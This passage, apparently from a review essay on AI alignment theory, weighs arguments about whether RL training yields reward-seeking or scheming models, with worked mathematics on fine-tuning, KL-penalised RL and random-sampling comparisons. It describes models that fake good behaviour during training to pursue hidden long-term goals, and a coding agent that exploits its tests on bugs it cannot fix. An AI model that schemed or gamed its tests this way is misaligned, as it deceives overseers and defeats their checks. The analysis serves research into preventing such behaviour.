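Turner concludes that researchers are not justified in assuming that RL produces a model that wants reward. Training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded answer, and those might be a habit of reading error messages carefully. He blames the word "reward" for some of the confusion, and thinks people would worry less about models wanting it if the field had called it something else. His claim covers pretraining followed by light training on human feedback, and explicitly excludes systems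 that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. A coding agent that has gone through a lot of RLVR is at best on the edge of this scope.

Critics pointed to systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a trained network with a search through future moves. They argued that with enough search, the program finds the winning moves even if its network has learned shortcuts. Turner answered that in practice the search still relies on the network's evaluations. He considers the best opposing argument to be that human brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement, and humans often do care about things closely tied to their own reward signals.

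But the equation itself describes selection, so it doesn't refute selection arguments. If two patterns get a similar number of chances to act, one that earns reward in 90 tasks out of 100 will be reinforced more than one that earns it in 60, even though nothing in the algorithm refers to a desire for reward. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model relies on this kind of difference.

By Turner's argument, we can't conclude that a model wants reward just because it was trained on reward. But a pattern that tracks reward across many tasks still has an advantage if it exists. Whether one develops depends on what the pretrained model tends to try, and on whether a narrower pattern already dominates so much that the model rarely tries anything else.

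Hubinger, who worries about schemers far more than Turner does, also doubts that models will care about the reward signal itself. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he calls this "probably pretty unlikely". The signal could mean the output of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and either is complicated to specify in the concepts a model ordinarily uses. He expects goals that refer to something more familiar, such as people. Developers could also change the stored number without changing their instructions, and then penalise a model that followed the number.

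Carlsmith describes an easier way for a model to become reward-seeking. Training on human ratings might give the model something like a desire for human approval before it knows anything about its own training. When it later learns how the ratings work, gradient descent would need only a small change to redirect that desire towards the raters' judgements. If he's right, the goals a model forms early make some kinds of reward-seeking much easier to reach than others.

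### What pretraining teaches first

David Wheaton gives a reassuring argument about the starting point, and puts the chance of deceptive alignment in transformative AI at under 1 per cent by default. (*Deceptive alignment* is, roughly, another name for scheming.) His argument depends on the order in which a model acquires four things: goals of some kind, goals that extend beyond the episode, an understanding of what the developers want, and *situational awareness*, which is the model's knowledge that it is in training and that its actions affect how training will change it.

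The safe order is as follows.

1. Pretraining teaches the model about following directions and ethical limits, but gives it no long-term goals and no situational awareness.
2. Fine-tuning starts to make the model pursue goals. Its concept of what the developers want is already there, so training can attach its motivation to that concept.
3. Some training examples distinguish the intended goal from nearby substitutes, and they correct the model when it pursues the wrong one.
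4. Long-term goals and situational awareness arrive only afterwards, when the model already has the intended goal.

The model's concept of what the developers want needn't be perfect. Suppose the model wants to follow directions within ethical limits but has misunderstood one of those limits. It can't be faking good behaviour with respect to that limit, because it has no second, more accurate concept of what the developers want. When the mistake lowers its reward, training improves the concept, and the goal improves with it. By contrast, a model that wants paperclips has separate concepts of its own goal and the developers' goal, so it can pursue its own goal by pretending to care about theirs.

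Wheaton also doubts that gradient descent would create the ingredients of scheming one at a time. A long-term goal and situational awareness each help a model to scheme only if it also has the other. As a crude illustration, let h be the strength of the long-term goal and s the degree of situational awareness, and let the reward gained by scheming be h × s. When both are zero, increasing either one alone adds no reward, so the gradient is zero.

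The argument fails in the same model if s is already 0.5 for some unrelated reason, because every small increase in h then raises reward. A model can learn about its situation for such reasons. Hubinger notes that a language model has to know a lot about machine learning to predict text on the subject, and that an agent needs to understand its own position to make good plans. Carlsmith thinks that a capable model fresh from pretraining may be close to situational awareness, since it has most of the general knowledge and lacks only the information that this knowledge applies to itself. Wheaton can still answer that the product favors scheming too much, because a goal that extends only slightly further than before gives a model no reason to play along with a long training process.

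Step 3 looks weaker, because the corrections work only if pursuing the intended goal earns more reward than pursuing the substitute. In Kokotajlo's example it doesn't, because the scorers can reward only the appearance of honesty. Training would then move the model away from a goal it had understood correctly. Wheaton's figure leaves out some of these bad outcomes, because he sets aside models that optimise directly for reward. He also limits the argument to areas with plentiful pretraining data, such as text, and accepts that it may not apply to robotics.

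Step 4 depends on developers' choices. Wheaton expects them to train for long-term goals eventually but to begin with shorter tasks, which leaves time for the corrections. Carlsmith replies that models may acquire some long-term aims early, because developers already want them to refuse to help with a bomb even if it wouldn't go off for decades. A model could also form a long-term goal after it becomes situationally aware, perhaps by reflecting on what it really wants. In that case, earlier safe training would help only if it had shaped what the model reflects on.

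Hubinger agrees with Wheaton about much of the order in which a model learns about the world and acquires the intended goals. He points out that developers use far more computing power for pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than for fine-tuning, which mostly improves its goals. He therefore expects a model to understand what its developers want before its own goals match it. Wheaton concludes that training can simply point the model at a concept it already has. Hubinger thinks pointing is hard and that there is an easier way to use the knowledge.

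### When the path leads to a schemer

In his high-path-dependence case, Hubinger compares routes through training by how many changes each one needs and how much reward each change adds. Early in training, a model has *proxies*, rough goals that correlate with reward, such as reaching the right-hand side of the screen in the coin game. The three kinds of model in his Bible analogy correspond to three things training might do with those proxies.

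Training produces a Christ only if it perfects the proxies before the model understands its own training. Hubinger considers this very unlikely for a complicated aim. Once a proxy works fairly well, refining it further improves performance only a little, while improving the model's knowledge of the world helps more, so the model will probably learn what training is for while its proxies are still flawed.

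To become a Luther, a model must have its proxies replaced by a pointer to what it knows about the developers' wishes. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but if the duckling sees a human first, it follows the human instead. A model might similarly learn to do whatever a certain person says, or whatever some computer file contains. Each slightly wrong pointer lowers the model's reward until training corrects it, so he expects many corrections.

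To produce a Pascal, training only has to extend the model's proxy goals into the future. A model that wanted gold coins in this episode now wants them forever. If it understands its training, it can work out that it should do whatever is rewarded until it is free to collect coins. It immediately starts using everything it knows about what the developers want, and reward rises about as high as that knowledge allows. After that, wanting stamps instead of coins wouldn't change the reward, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change.

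Carlsmith develops this into his *nearest max-reward goal* argument. By the time a model becomes situationally aware, it probably has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. That awareness would let it deliberately pursue reward in training, but its goal doesn't yet give it a reason to. According to the argument, gradient descent will then make whichever change most easily gets the model to maximum reward, and that change will make it a schemer.

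The starting point is central, but it isn't reassuring by itself. Even if developers keep scheming goals out of the model until it becomes situationally aware, they also have to bring its goal close enough to a harmless, fully rewarded goal. Otherwise, the nearest goal that improves reward may still be a scheming one.

Carlsmith mainly doubts that small steps can reach that goal. Suppose training will continue for another month. If the model cares only about coins it can get in the next hour, playing along for a month is pointless, and it remains pointless if the model's horizon grows to two hours or a day. Gradient descent measures the slope at the current weights, so it can't detect a benefit that begins only when the horizon passes a month. Hubinger describes a gradual route to a Luther, in which a new circuit starts to influence the model's actions, earns more reward than the old proxies,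 and slowly takes over. But he presents the change from "this episode" to "forever" as a single edit.

Carlsmith doesn't think this rules scheming out, because a network with so many weights may have a smooth route to it that nobody has thought of. For example, a model might already have a faint long-term motive alongside its short-term ones. If that motive occasionally leads the model to play along, training could strengthen the motive without passing through every time horizon in between. This again depends on what the model already contains when reward-based training begins.

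Even if gradient descent can find scheming goals, they may not be the nearest ones. Carlsmith thinks they are nearest because they are so common. In a revised version of the restaurant example, Bob has ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of his house. If all 110 locations are independent and equally likely to be close, the nearest restaurant has a 91 per cent chance of being Chinese.

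Carlsmith weakens this argument considerably in a footnote, by noting that the Chinese restaurants might all be in one neighbourhood. If they were all at the same spot, they would count as one location among eleven, and the chance that the nearest restaurant is Chinese would be about 9 per cent. Scheming goals could well be clustered like this, since a model that cares only about the current episode needs a longer time horizon to adopt any of them. If lengthening the horizon is difficult, the existence of billions of scheming goals that require it doesn't make it easier.

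There is also reason to expect a harmless goal nearby, because early training has already pushed the model towards things that earn reward. A model that collects round gold objects needs only a small correction to collect gold coins, and a model with a slightly odd idea of honesty may need only a better one. Another model might mostly pursue gold but sometimes follow its curiosity even when that earns less reward, and training could remove the curiosity. Carlsmith says he doesn't really understand why Hubinger expects the harmless route to be so long, when training might go straight to a harmless goal that earns full reward. He also observes that making the model a reward-seeker would use its knowledge of training just as well as making it a schemer.

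The comparison changes again if the model doesn't keep its goal in one replaceable part. Carlsmith considers a model made of tangled habits, impulses and patterns of attention, most of them concerned with the current episode. To make such a model scheme, training would have to redirect many of these towards the distant future and perhaps build new machinery for working out how good behaviour now serves long-term goals. Moving the model from one short-term aim to a better-rewarded one looks much easier. He thinks this gives non-schemers a more substantial advantage than the nearness of their goals does, though he still finds the two path-based arguments together fairly worrying. The advantage is greatest when episodes are short, and it should shrink as developers train models on longer tasks.

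## What the mathematics says about where training ends

Carlsmith's argument about the nearest fully rewarded goal assumes that gradient descent tends to end at a good solution close to its start. For some simplified models, mathematicians can prove this and give an exact meaning to "close". For others, they can show under what conditions pretraining affects the result of fine-tuning.

### Networks that stay near their start

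Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x of a network with weights θ, and θ₀ for the weights at the start of training. If training changes the weights only slightly, a linear approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output on x changes per unit change in each weight. In the lazy regime, the linear approximation to f built from this gradient stays accurate throughout training.

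When training minimises squared error, gradient descent in the linear approximation finds the solution nearest to the starting weights. Each step moves the weights by a combination of the gradients of the model's outputs on the training examples. In the linear approximation these gradients never change, so the total movement is also a combination of them. Any other weights that fit the data equally well must differ from the trained weights by a vector that leaves every training output unchanged. That vector is at right angles to all the gradients, and therefore to the total movement, so by Pythagoras' theorem the other weights are further from the start.

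*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives a slightly more general version. If training updates some weights in larger steps than others, it ends at the solution with the smallest *weighted* distance from the start, where changes to those weights count for less. Which solution is nearest therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the starting point.

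We can also use this to predict what happens on inputs outside the training set. The change in output on a new input depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the training gradients, and if they are at right angles, the output doesn't change. A lazy pretrained model would therefore keep its old behaviour on inputs that are unrelated, in this sense, to its fine-tuning data. Counting the other solutions wouldn't improve the prediction, because training ends at the nearest one. But we can't tell from the theorem whether that solution is a schemer.

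*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives a test for whether training with squared error is lazy. Training is lazy if the initial error times the curvature (how quickly the slope changes as the weights move), divided by the square of the slope, is much less than 1.

Consider a model with one weight, w, whose output is w². If it starts at w = 10 and the target is 101, the error is 1, the curvature is 2 and the slope is 20, so the ratio of error times curvature to slope squared is 2/400, or 0.005. The linear approximation predicts that training will end at w = 10.05, and the correct value is 10.0499. If the model starts at w = 1 with the same target, the ratio is 50, and the approximation predicts 51 when the correct value is still about 10.05.

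By this test, a model is more likely to be lazy if its outputs are already close to the training targets, which is a reason to expect the theory to fit fine-tuning better than training from scratch. Chizat and colleagues also made ordinary image-recognition networks lazier by rescaling them and found that they performed worse, in some cases no better than linear methods. They conclude that laziness probably doesn't explain the success of deep learning. But their networks weren't pretrained, so whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy still has to be measured.

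The proof that training ends at the nearest solution also needs a fixed set of training examples, and RL doesn't have one. The model trains on answers it generates, so the gradients change as its behaviour changes. There may also be no good solution nearby. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call it a hypothesis that large networks have one close to most starting points, and they point out that counterexamples are easy to construct.

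### How pretraining can change the penalty

A *diagonal linear network* is one of the simplest models that can leave the lazy regime. It gives each input feature two weights, u and v, and multiplies them to get the feature's coefficient, β = uv. To produce its output, the network multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds the results, so it can only compute linear functions.

Training this model is more complicated than training an ordinary linear model because the slope for u is proportional to v and the slope for v is proportional to u. The coefficient uv therefore changes at a rate proportional to u² + v². The model learns a feature quickly if its weights are large, but very slowly at first if they are near zero. Pretraining changes the sizes of the weights, so it also changes how fast the model later learns each feature.

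In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) work out exactly how pretraining affects fine-tuning in a diagonal linear network. They pretrain the network on one task until it fits perfectly. Then they keep what the first layer has learned but reset the network's output to zero, using two sets of weights that cancel. They restart the second layer at a size they choose and fine-tune the network on another task until it fits that perfectly too.

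The theorem states that, of the solutions that fit the data, fine-tuning ends at the one that minimizes a certain penalty. This penalty arises from gradient descent and is not added to the loss. Its form depends on the pretrained coefficients, the overall size of the original weights, the balance between the two layers, and the size of the second layer's weights when that layer restarts.

Suppose there are two features and the only fine-tuning example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit this example. If pretraining left coefficients of 4 and 1, the theorem's limiting cases give the following results.

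| Kind of fine-tuning | Penalty | Solution (β₁, β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | β₁²/4 + β₂² | (1, 0.5) |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | β₁² + β₂² | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Sparse, independent of pretraining | \|β₁\| + \|β₂\| | (0, 1) |

The penalty in the top row is a weighted distance, as in the lazy regime. Pretraining made the first feature strong, so training changes it faster and the penalty for moving it is smaller. If we swap the pretrained coefficients, the top-row solution changes to about (0.12, 0.94), but the other two solutions stay the same. So fine-tuning can search locally from a pretrained network and still end at a solution that doesn't depend on what the network learned in pretraining. Critics of global selection reasoning can't assume that the starting point matters just because training proceeds in small steps.

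Anguita and colleagues also prove that the penalty can't both depend on pretraining as strongly as possible and favour sparse solutions (those that use few features) as strongly as possible. A network between these extremes can do some of both, which helps when the new task needs only some of the features from the old one.

The balance between the layers has no effect on which function the network learns in pretraining, but it does affect which one it learns in fine-tuning. Two pretrained networks can therefore compute exactly the same function, go through identical fine-tuning, and end up computing different functions. If something similar is true of language models, a developer can't learn everything relevant about the starting point by testing the pretrained model's behaviour.

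To see whether the theory applies beyond diagonal networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image-recognition network on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this with fifty random choices of classes. Changing the corresponding weight sizes affected how well the network handled new images, mostly in the predicted direction, although the order of some settings was inconsistent. The experiment supports the claim that these sizes matter in a realistic network. It doesn't test the formula for the penalty, because it didn't control how many features the tasks needed or shared.

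### Inherited false features

Resetting the output to zero makes the mathematics easier, but a language model starts fine-tuning with its pretrained behavior intact. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies the case where the network keeps its pretrained coefficients. It considers the limit where each feature's two weights are equal in size, so a feature unused in pretraining starts with both weights close to zero.

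In this limit, the main part of the penalty is |β| for a new feature. For an inherited feature, it is zero if the coefficient keeps its sign and 2|β| if the sign changes. The size of the pretrained coefficient affects only a smaller correction.

In the same example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, suppose pretraining left a positive coefficient on the first feature and none on the second. The solution (2, 0) now has zero penalty, while (0, 1) has a penalty of 1, so fine-tuning ends at (2, 0). If only the second feature is relevant to the task, the network has kept a false feature and failed to learn the true one. The leading penalty doesn't favour removing false features that were there at the start.

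More data can remove it. If we add an example with inputs (1, −1) and target −1, the only solution that fits both examples is (0, 1), wherever training begins. Declèves and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for data without errors. Let s be the number of relevant features, f the number of inherited false ones, m the number of relevant features that are missing or have the wrong sign, and d the total number of features. With high probability, fine-tuning recovers the true function exactly if the number of examples is at least a constant times s + f + m log d, plus a small term for the desired confidence.

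For example, suppose there are a million features, of which 100 are relevant. If pretraining found 95 of the relevant ones with the right signs but also left 50 false ones, the main terms come to 100 + 50 + 5 × 13.8, or about 219. For a network that starts with no features, they come to about 1,482. These aren't numbers of examples, since we don't know the constant, but they show how much less data a network can need when it starts from a good place. With enough accurate data, both networks reach the same function, so the starting point affects only how much data training needs. Global selection reasoning works best in this situation.

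When the data is noisy, a network that trains until it fits every example perfectly also fits the errors, and it picks up new false features to do so. Declèves and colleagues show that, with enough examples, there is a point during training when the network has recovered all the relevant features and hasn't yet added any new false ones, and they give a rule for stopping there. If training stops much earlier, the network may miss some relevant features.

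Even when training stops at the right point, some inherited false features may remain, and Declèves and colleagues say that a larger sample can't rule this out in general. If developers instead add an explicit penalty on every feature to the loss, with a smaller penalty for inherited features, the final solution contains only relevant features, given enough data.

A false feature is only loosely analogous to a bad motive. The proofs assume random, independent inputs, and the simplest results for noisy data also assume that the relevant features have similar strengths and the noise isn't too large. More importantly, a false feature in this model measurably changes the output, so accurate data can expose it, whereas a schemer's motive may not affect its behaviour in training.

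### Combining reward with the starting model

For RL with a KL penalty, Korbak and colleagues' formula gives the best policy exactly. The proof is short, and Lambert goes through it line by line. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where each sum runs over all possible answers y. Combining the two sums gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

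Let Z be the total of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z adds up to 1. Then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the starting model, the reward and β. Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, π* is the best possible policy.

In the Bayesian reading of this formula, exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the likelihood. For any two answers a and b,

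log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The starting model's preference and the difference in reward add together. In this mathematical model, global selection reasoning is therefore a good approximation when the reward difference divided by β is much larger than the starting log-odds, and a bad one when it is much smaller.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single answer. This matters for exploits that take several steps. If a coding agent has to do four unusual things in a row to exploit its tests, and each has a 10 per cent chance, the exploit's starting probability is 0.01 per cent.

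Suppose the agent starts with a 0.01 per cent probability of exploiting the tests and a 10 per cent probability of solving the problem honestly. Both earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0. With β = 0.1, the optimum is 99.86 per cent honest solutions, 0.10 per cent exploits and 0.04 per cent failures. Exploits have become ten times as common, but honest solutions still outnumber them by 1,000 to 1.

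Suppose every honest solution earns slightly less than an exploit, perhaps because the scorer deducts marks for long programs. The exploit becomes as likely as the honest solutions when its reward advantage reaches β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β.

| β | Advantage needed to draw level | Honest solutions to exploits, if the advantage is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 905 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 368 to 1 |
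| 0.01 | 0.069 | 1 to 22 |

The same small flaw in the scoring is harmless at β = 0.1 but determines the outcome at β = 0.01. Neither the reward alone nor the starting model alone is enough to predict which will happen.

The calculation also has to be done separately for each prompt. If the agent has no chance of fixing a particular bug honestly, its only alternative to the exploit is failure, and at β = 0.1 the exploit's probability rises from 0.01 per cent to 69 per cent. The optimal agent therefore usually cheats on bugs it can't fix, even though it is almost perfectly honest on the ones it can.

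A real run may miss this optimum because the network can't represent π* exactly. Korbak and colleagues also admit that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence when Bai and colleagues trained on human feedback.

### Removing the penalty

Without the KL penalty, the reward doesn't determine how the agent divides its probability among top-scoring answers, so we have to look at the training algorithm.

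*Natural policy gradient* is an algorithm that measures the size of a step by how much the model's outputs change, not by how far its weights move. Imagine that the agent has a separate adjustable number for each strategy and that we know every strategy's expected reward exactly. Each step then multiplies the probability of a strategy by exp(ηr), where η is the step size and r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After t steps,

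π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(ηt · r(y))

This is the formula for the penalised optimum with ηt in place of 1/β, so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty. If honest solutions and exploits earn the same reward, the ratio between them stays at 1,000 to 1. Any lasting difference in reward eventually outweighs the starting ratio, which only determines how long this takes. If exploits earn 0.1 more and η is 0.1, the ratio falls to 1 to 1 after about 690 steps and to 1 to 1,000 after another 690. An advantage of 0.01 would take ten times as long.

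In practice, too, stopping training once the model reaches a given KL divergence from its starting point often has much the same effect as an explicit KL penalty, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Some common RL algorithms also limit how much the policy can change at each step, so a run without an explicit penalty may still be somewhat restrained.

The ordinary policy gradient can lead to a different result even when expectations are exact. It changes each strategy's number in proportion to how often the agent uses that strategy. If honest solutions and exploits earn the same reward, the number for honest solutions rises faster because they are more common, and their lead grows beyond 1,000 to 1 until the failures disappear.

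If exploits earn more reward, they still dominate eventually under ordinary policy gradient, but this may take far longer than under natural policy gradient. Once failures have disappeared and one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, the log-odds of an exploit change about 500 times more slowly with the same step size. Developers could easily stop training long before exploits dominate.

Real runs also have to estimate rewards from samples. If the agent has a constant 0.01 per cent chance of trying the exploit on each attempt, it first does so after 10,000 attempts on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't in its first 10,000. Until it does, the exploit's reward has no effect on training, however large. Meanwhile, each rewarded honest solution makes the untried alternatives a little less likely. Two runs from the same model could therefore end differently because only one happened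 to sample the exploit early.

This gives some support to the objection that RL can't reinforce what a model never tries, but the size of the run matters. A million attempts at the same probability should produce about 100 exploits. An exploit that needs eight unusual steps instead of four would have a probability of one in 100 million, so the same run would probably never find it.

### Strategies that share weights

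All these calculations treat honest solving and exploiting as separate strategies, so the reward for one affects the other only because their probabilities must sum to 1. A real network uses the same weights for both, so training on one answer can make another more or less likely, even one the model has never produced.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses this effect using the same kind of gradient overlap that appears in the lazy regime. For a small RL update, the change in one output depends on how much its gradients overlap with those of the answers in training. Part of this overlap comes from the similarity between the model's internal representations of different texts. Tomihari measured an average similarity of 0.61 in a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.66 in one with 3 billion, where 1 means that two representations point in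 the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles.

When these similarities are never negative, this part of a positive update most boosts the word fragment the model has just produced, even in a different context. Tomihari offers this to explain why RL tends to make models more confident and their answers less varied. The rest of the overlap depends on how changes in the weights alter the representations, and can better distinguish between contexts.

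For the coding agent, the expected wait of 10,000 attempts could therefore be too high or too low. Suppose that opening the test file is the first of the exploit's four steps and also a good way to start an honest repair. Rewarding honest repairs might raise the probability of that step from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If nothing else changed, the exploit would become five times as likely, and the average wait would fall to 2,000 attempts. But if the successful repairs always left the tests alone, training might make the whole exploit less likely before the agent had tried it.

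Sharing weights matters even more once the agent has found the exploit. The formula predicts that the agent will cheat on the bugs it can't fix and almost never on the ones it can. In a real network, cheating learned on impossible bugs can spread to easy ones, and honesty can spread the other way. We can't tell from the rewards or the starting probabilities which effect will be stronger.

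## Comparing gradient descent with random sampling of networks

Hubinger proposes predicting what training produces by counting weight settings. This is reasonable if randomly drawn networks that fit the training data behave like trained ones. If they behave differently, gradient descent must be biased toward some of the networks that fit the data.

### Guessing from scratch

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared randomly sampled networks with networks trained by SGD on tiny datasets. Their *guess-and-check* method redraws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network labels all the training images correctly and its loss falls below a threshold. A solution's chance of being found therefore depends only on its *volume*, the share of weight space it occupies. The task was to distinguish two classes of small photographs, given between 2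 and 24 training images. The guessed networks did about as well on new photographs as the networks trained with SGD.

The datasets had to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows so fast with the number of examples. A network that labelled images by tossing a coin would get 24 right about once in 17 million tries. For larger problems, Chiang and colleagues used methods such as pattern search, which picks a weight at random, moves it by a fixed step, and shrinks the step when no move helps. Pattern search also matched SGD when there were few examples. But it is a local search from a random start, so this part of the result shows that training can work without gradients, but doesn't show that the starting point is irrelevant.

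Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already studied a much bigger problem indirectly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.9 million weights, and was trained on 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times, each time from new random weights, and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 new images. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label those images.

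Random networks that fit 10,000 images are too rare to find by guessing. Mingard and colleagues instead used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that exactly matches randomly drawn networks with infinitely wide layers, to estimate how often random networks that fit the training data would produce each labelling. The estimates agreed closely with the results of SGD. The 913 labellings that both methods produced accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. A few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the results under either method. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random draws.

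Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other network designs, for clothing images and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They also tested the lazy-regime theory of very wide networks trained in very small steps. The labellings it reproduced accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs, so in this case random sampling described training better than this linear approximation did.

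The agreement is less relevant to a pretrained model than it looks, because each of the million runs had its own starting point. Suppose half of all random starts lead to solution A and half to solution B, and a random draw also gives A half the time. Counting then predicts the proportions perfectly, even if the starting point completely determines the result of every run. Someone who knew a run's starting point could predict its result much better than counting could. Developers who fine-tune a language model know the starting point, and they use the same one every time.

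### Did later work confirm it?

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later tests with opposite results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein repeated guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples and found that the guessed networks did worse than SGD on new data. They attributed Chiang and colleagues' result to how those experiments initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues used a simulation technique from physics on larger datasets and found that typical networks with low training loss often matched or beat carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

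Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They trained networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, to recognise ten kinds of image from 30, 300 or 600 examples. Their sampling method takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts moves towards rarer combinations more readily. When the walk visits every combination about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each combination. Some walks took more than three weeks.

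Among random networks of the basic design that fitted all 30 handwritten training digits, the typical one classified 28.5 per cent of new digits correctly, while SGD averaged 55.9 per cent. With 600 training digits, the figures were 75.0 and 81.7 per cent. The gap also shrank with more examples in most of the other comparisons, although for the deeper network it sometimes grew slightly between 300 and 600. This pattern would explain why the earlier tests disagreed, though these networks are very small and their two-valued weights are unusual.

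It also suggests when counting should work. Networks that fit a lot of data have little room to differ, so gradient descent and random sampling tend to find similar ones. When the data leaves a question open, gradient descent can consistently arrive at an answer that few of the networks fitting the data would give. A long RL run provides a lot of data about how to earn reward but perhaps very little about what motive the model should have for earning it. The comparison with 30 examples may therefore be more relevant to predicting motives.

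### Why random networks generalise

Belrose and Pope point out that nearly all the functions that fit a dataset are useless on new data. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that random sampling avoids these functions under certain conditions. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data closely. It fits inside a large network of width W and depth D in an enormous number of ways, and with enough data, these copies take up more volume than the solutions that fail on new data. If a random large network fits n accurate examples, its chance of being wrong on a new input is at most roughly wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

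If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The amount of data required therefore depends partly on the size of the smallest good explanation. This is the same idea as Hubinger's example of programs with spare bits, now proved for a realistic kind of network. Madhow and Wang also show that random networks can still generalise when some training labels are wrong.

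The result depends on how weights translate into behaviour. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' results still hold with a different loss function, but not with a network design that lacks the usual preference for simple functions. The reference distribution is therefore weights drawn evenly within a particular kind of network, and a different kind would give different odds.

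Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to estimate such odds for a trained network. They start from the trained weights, move outwards in many random directions, and measure how far they can go before the network's behaviour changes noticeably. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability that randomly initialised weights fall in this region at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is about as likely as guessing 11 or 12 decimal digits correctly for each of the model's 31 million weights.

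The estimate covers only the region around one set of weights, and the method is much more likely to underestimate a volume than to overestimate it. A tiny probability also doesn't refute the comparison with random sampling, which concerns the relative volumes of networks that all fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised. They think training probably doesn't sample networks exactly in proportion to volume and fit. They find it more plausible that volume determines which region training ends up in, while gradient descent has its own biases within that region.

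In principle, this method could help test Hubinger's claim that schemers take up more of the weight space than non-schemers. Researchers would need a schemer and a non-schemer that perform equally well, and would then have to estimate the total volume of all the regions like each one, not just the region around each example.

### Guessing near a pretrained model

Guessing a language model from scratch is hopeless, but Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that guessing works surprisingly well near a pretrained one. They add a small random number to every weight and check whether the altered copy does better on a task. The *solution density* is the probability that it improves by at least a margin m:

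δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the pretrained weights, s is the score on the task, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.005 for each weight. If 50 out of 1,000 altered copies score at least five points higher than the original, the density for a margin of five points is 5 per cent.

Gan and Isola measured this for Qwen2.5, a family of language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The density rose steadily with size for each margin they tested. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of altered copies that at least matched the original rose from 0 per cent for the smallest model to 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. They call a neighbourhood with many such copies a *thicket*. For some tasks, most random changes help, and they suggest that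 this may partly explain why training on meaningless rewards sometimes improves a model.

A much simpler experiment indicates that thickets come from pretraining. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then tested it on straight lines. Without pretraining, none of the nearby networks did well. After pretraining on waves, lines and several other shapes, nearby networks continued the curve in different ways, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so random guessing didn't improve it. The results of random guessing therefore depended on what the network had already learned.

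### Does the search method matter?

Gan and Isola turn this into a training method called *RandOpt*. They make 5,000 altered copies of a model, score each on 200 training problems, and keep the best 50. They then have all 50 answer each new question and take the most common answer. The method uses no gradients, and each copy is made independently of the others.

They compared RandOpt with three methods that improve a model step by step. PPO and GRPO are RL methods that use gradients. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO compares several answers to the same question. *Evolution strategies* (ES) score many altered copies, move the weights towards the copies that did well, and repeat. All the methods had the same training budget. These are some of the Countdown results, in per cent:

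| Starting model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.8 | 21.9 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
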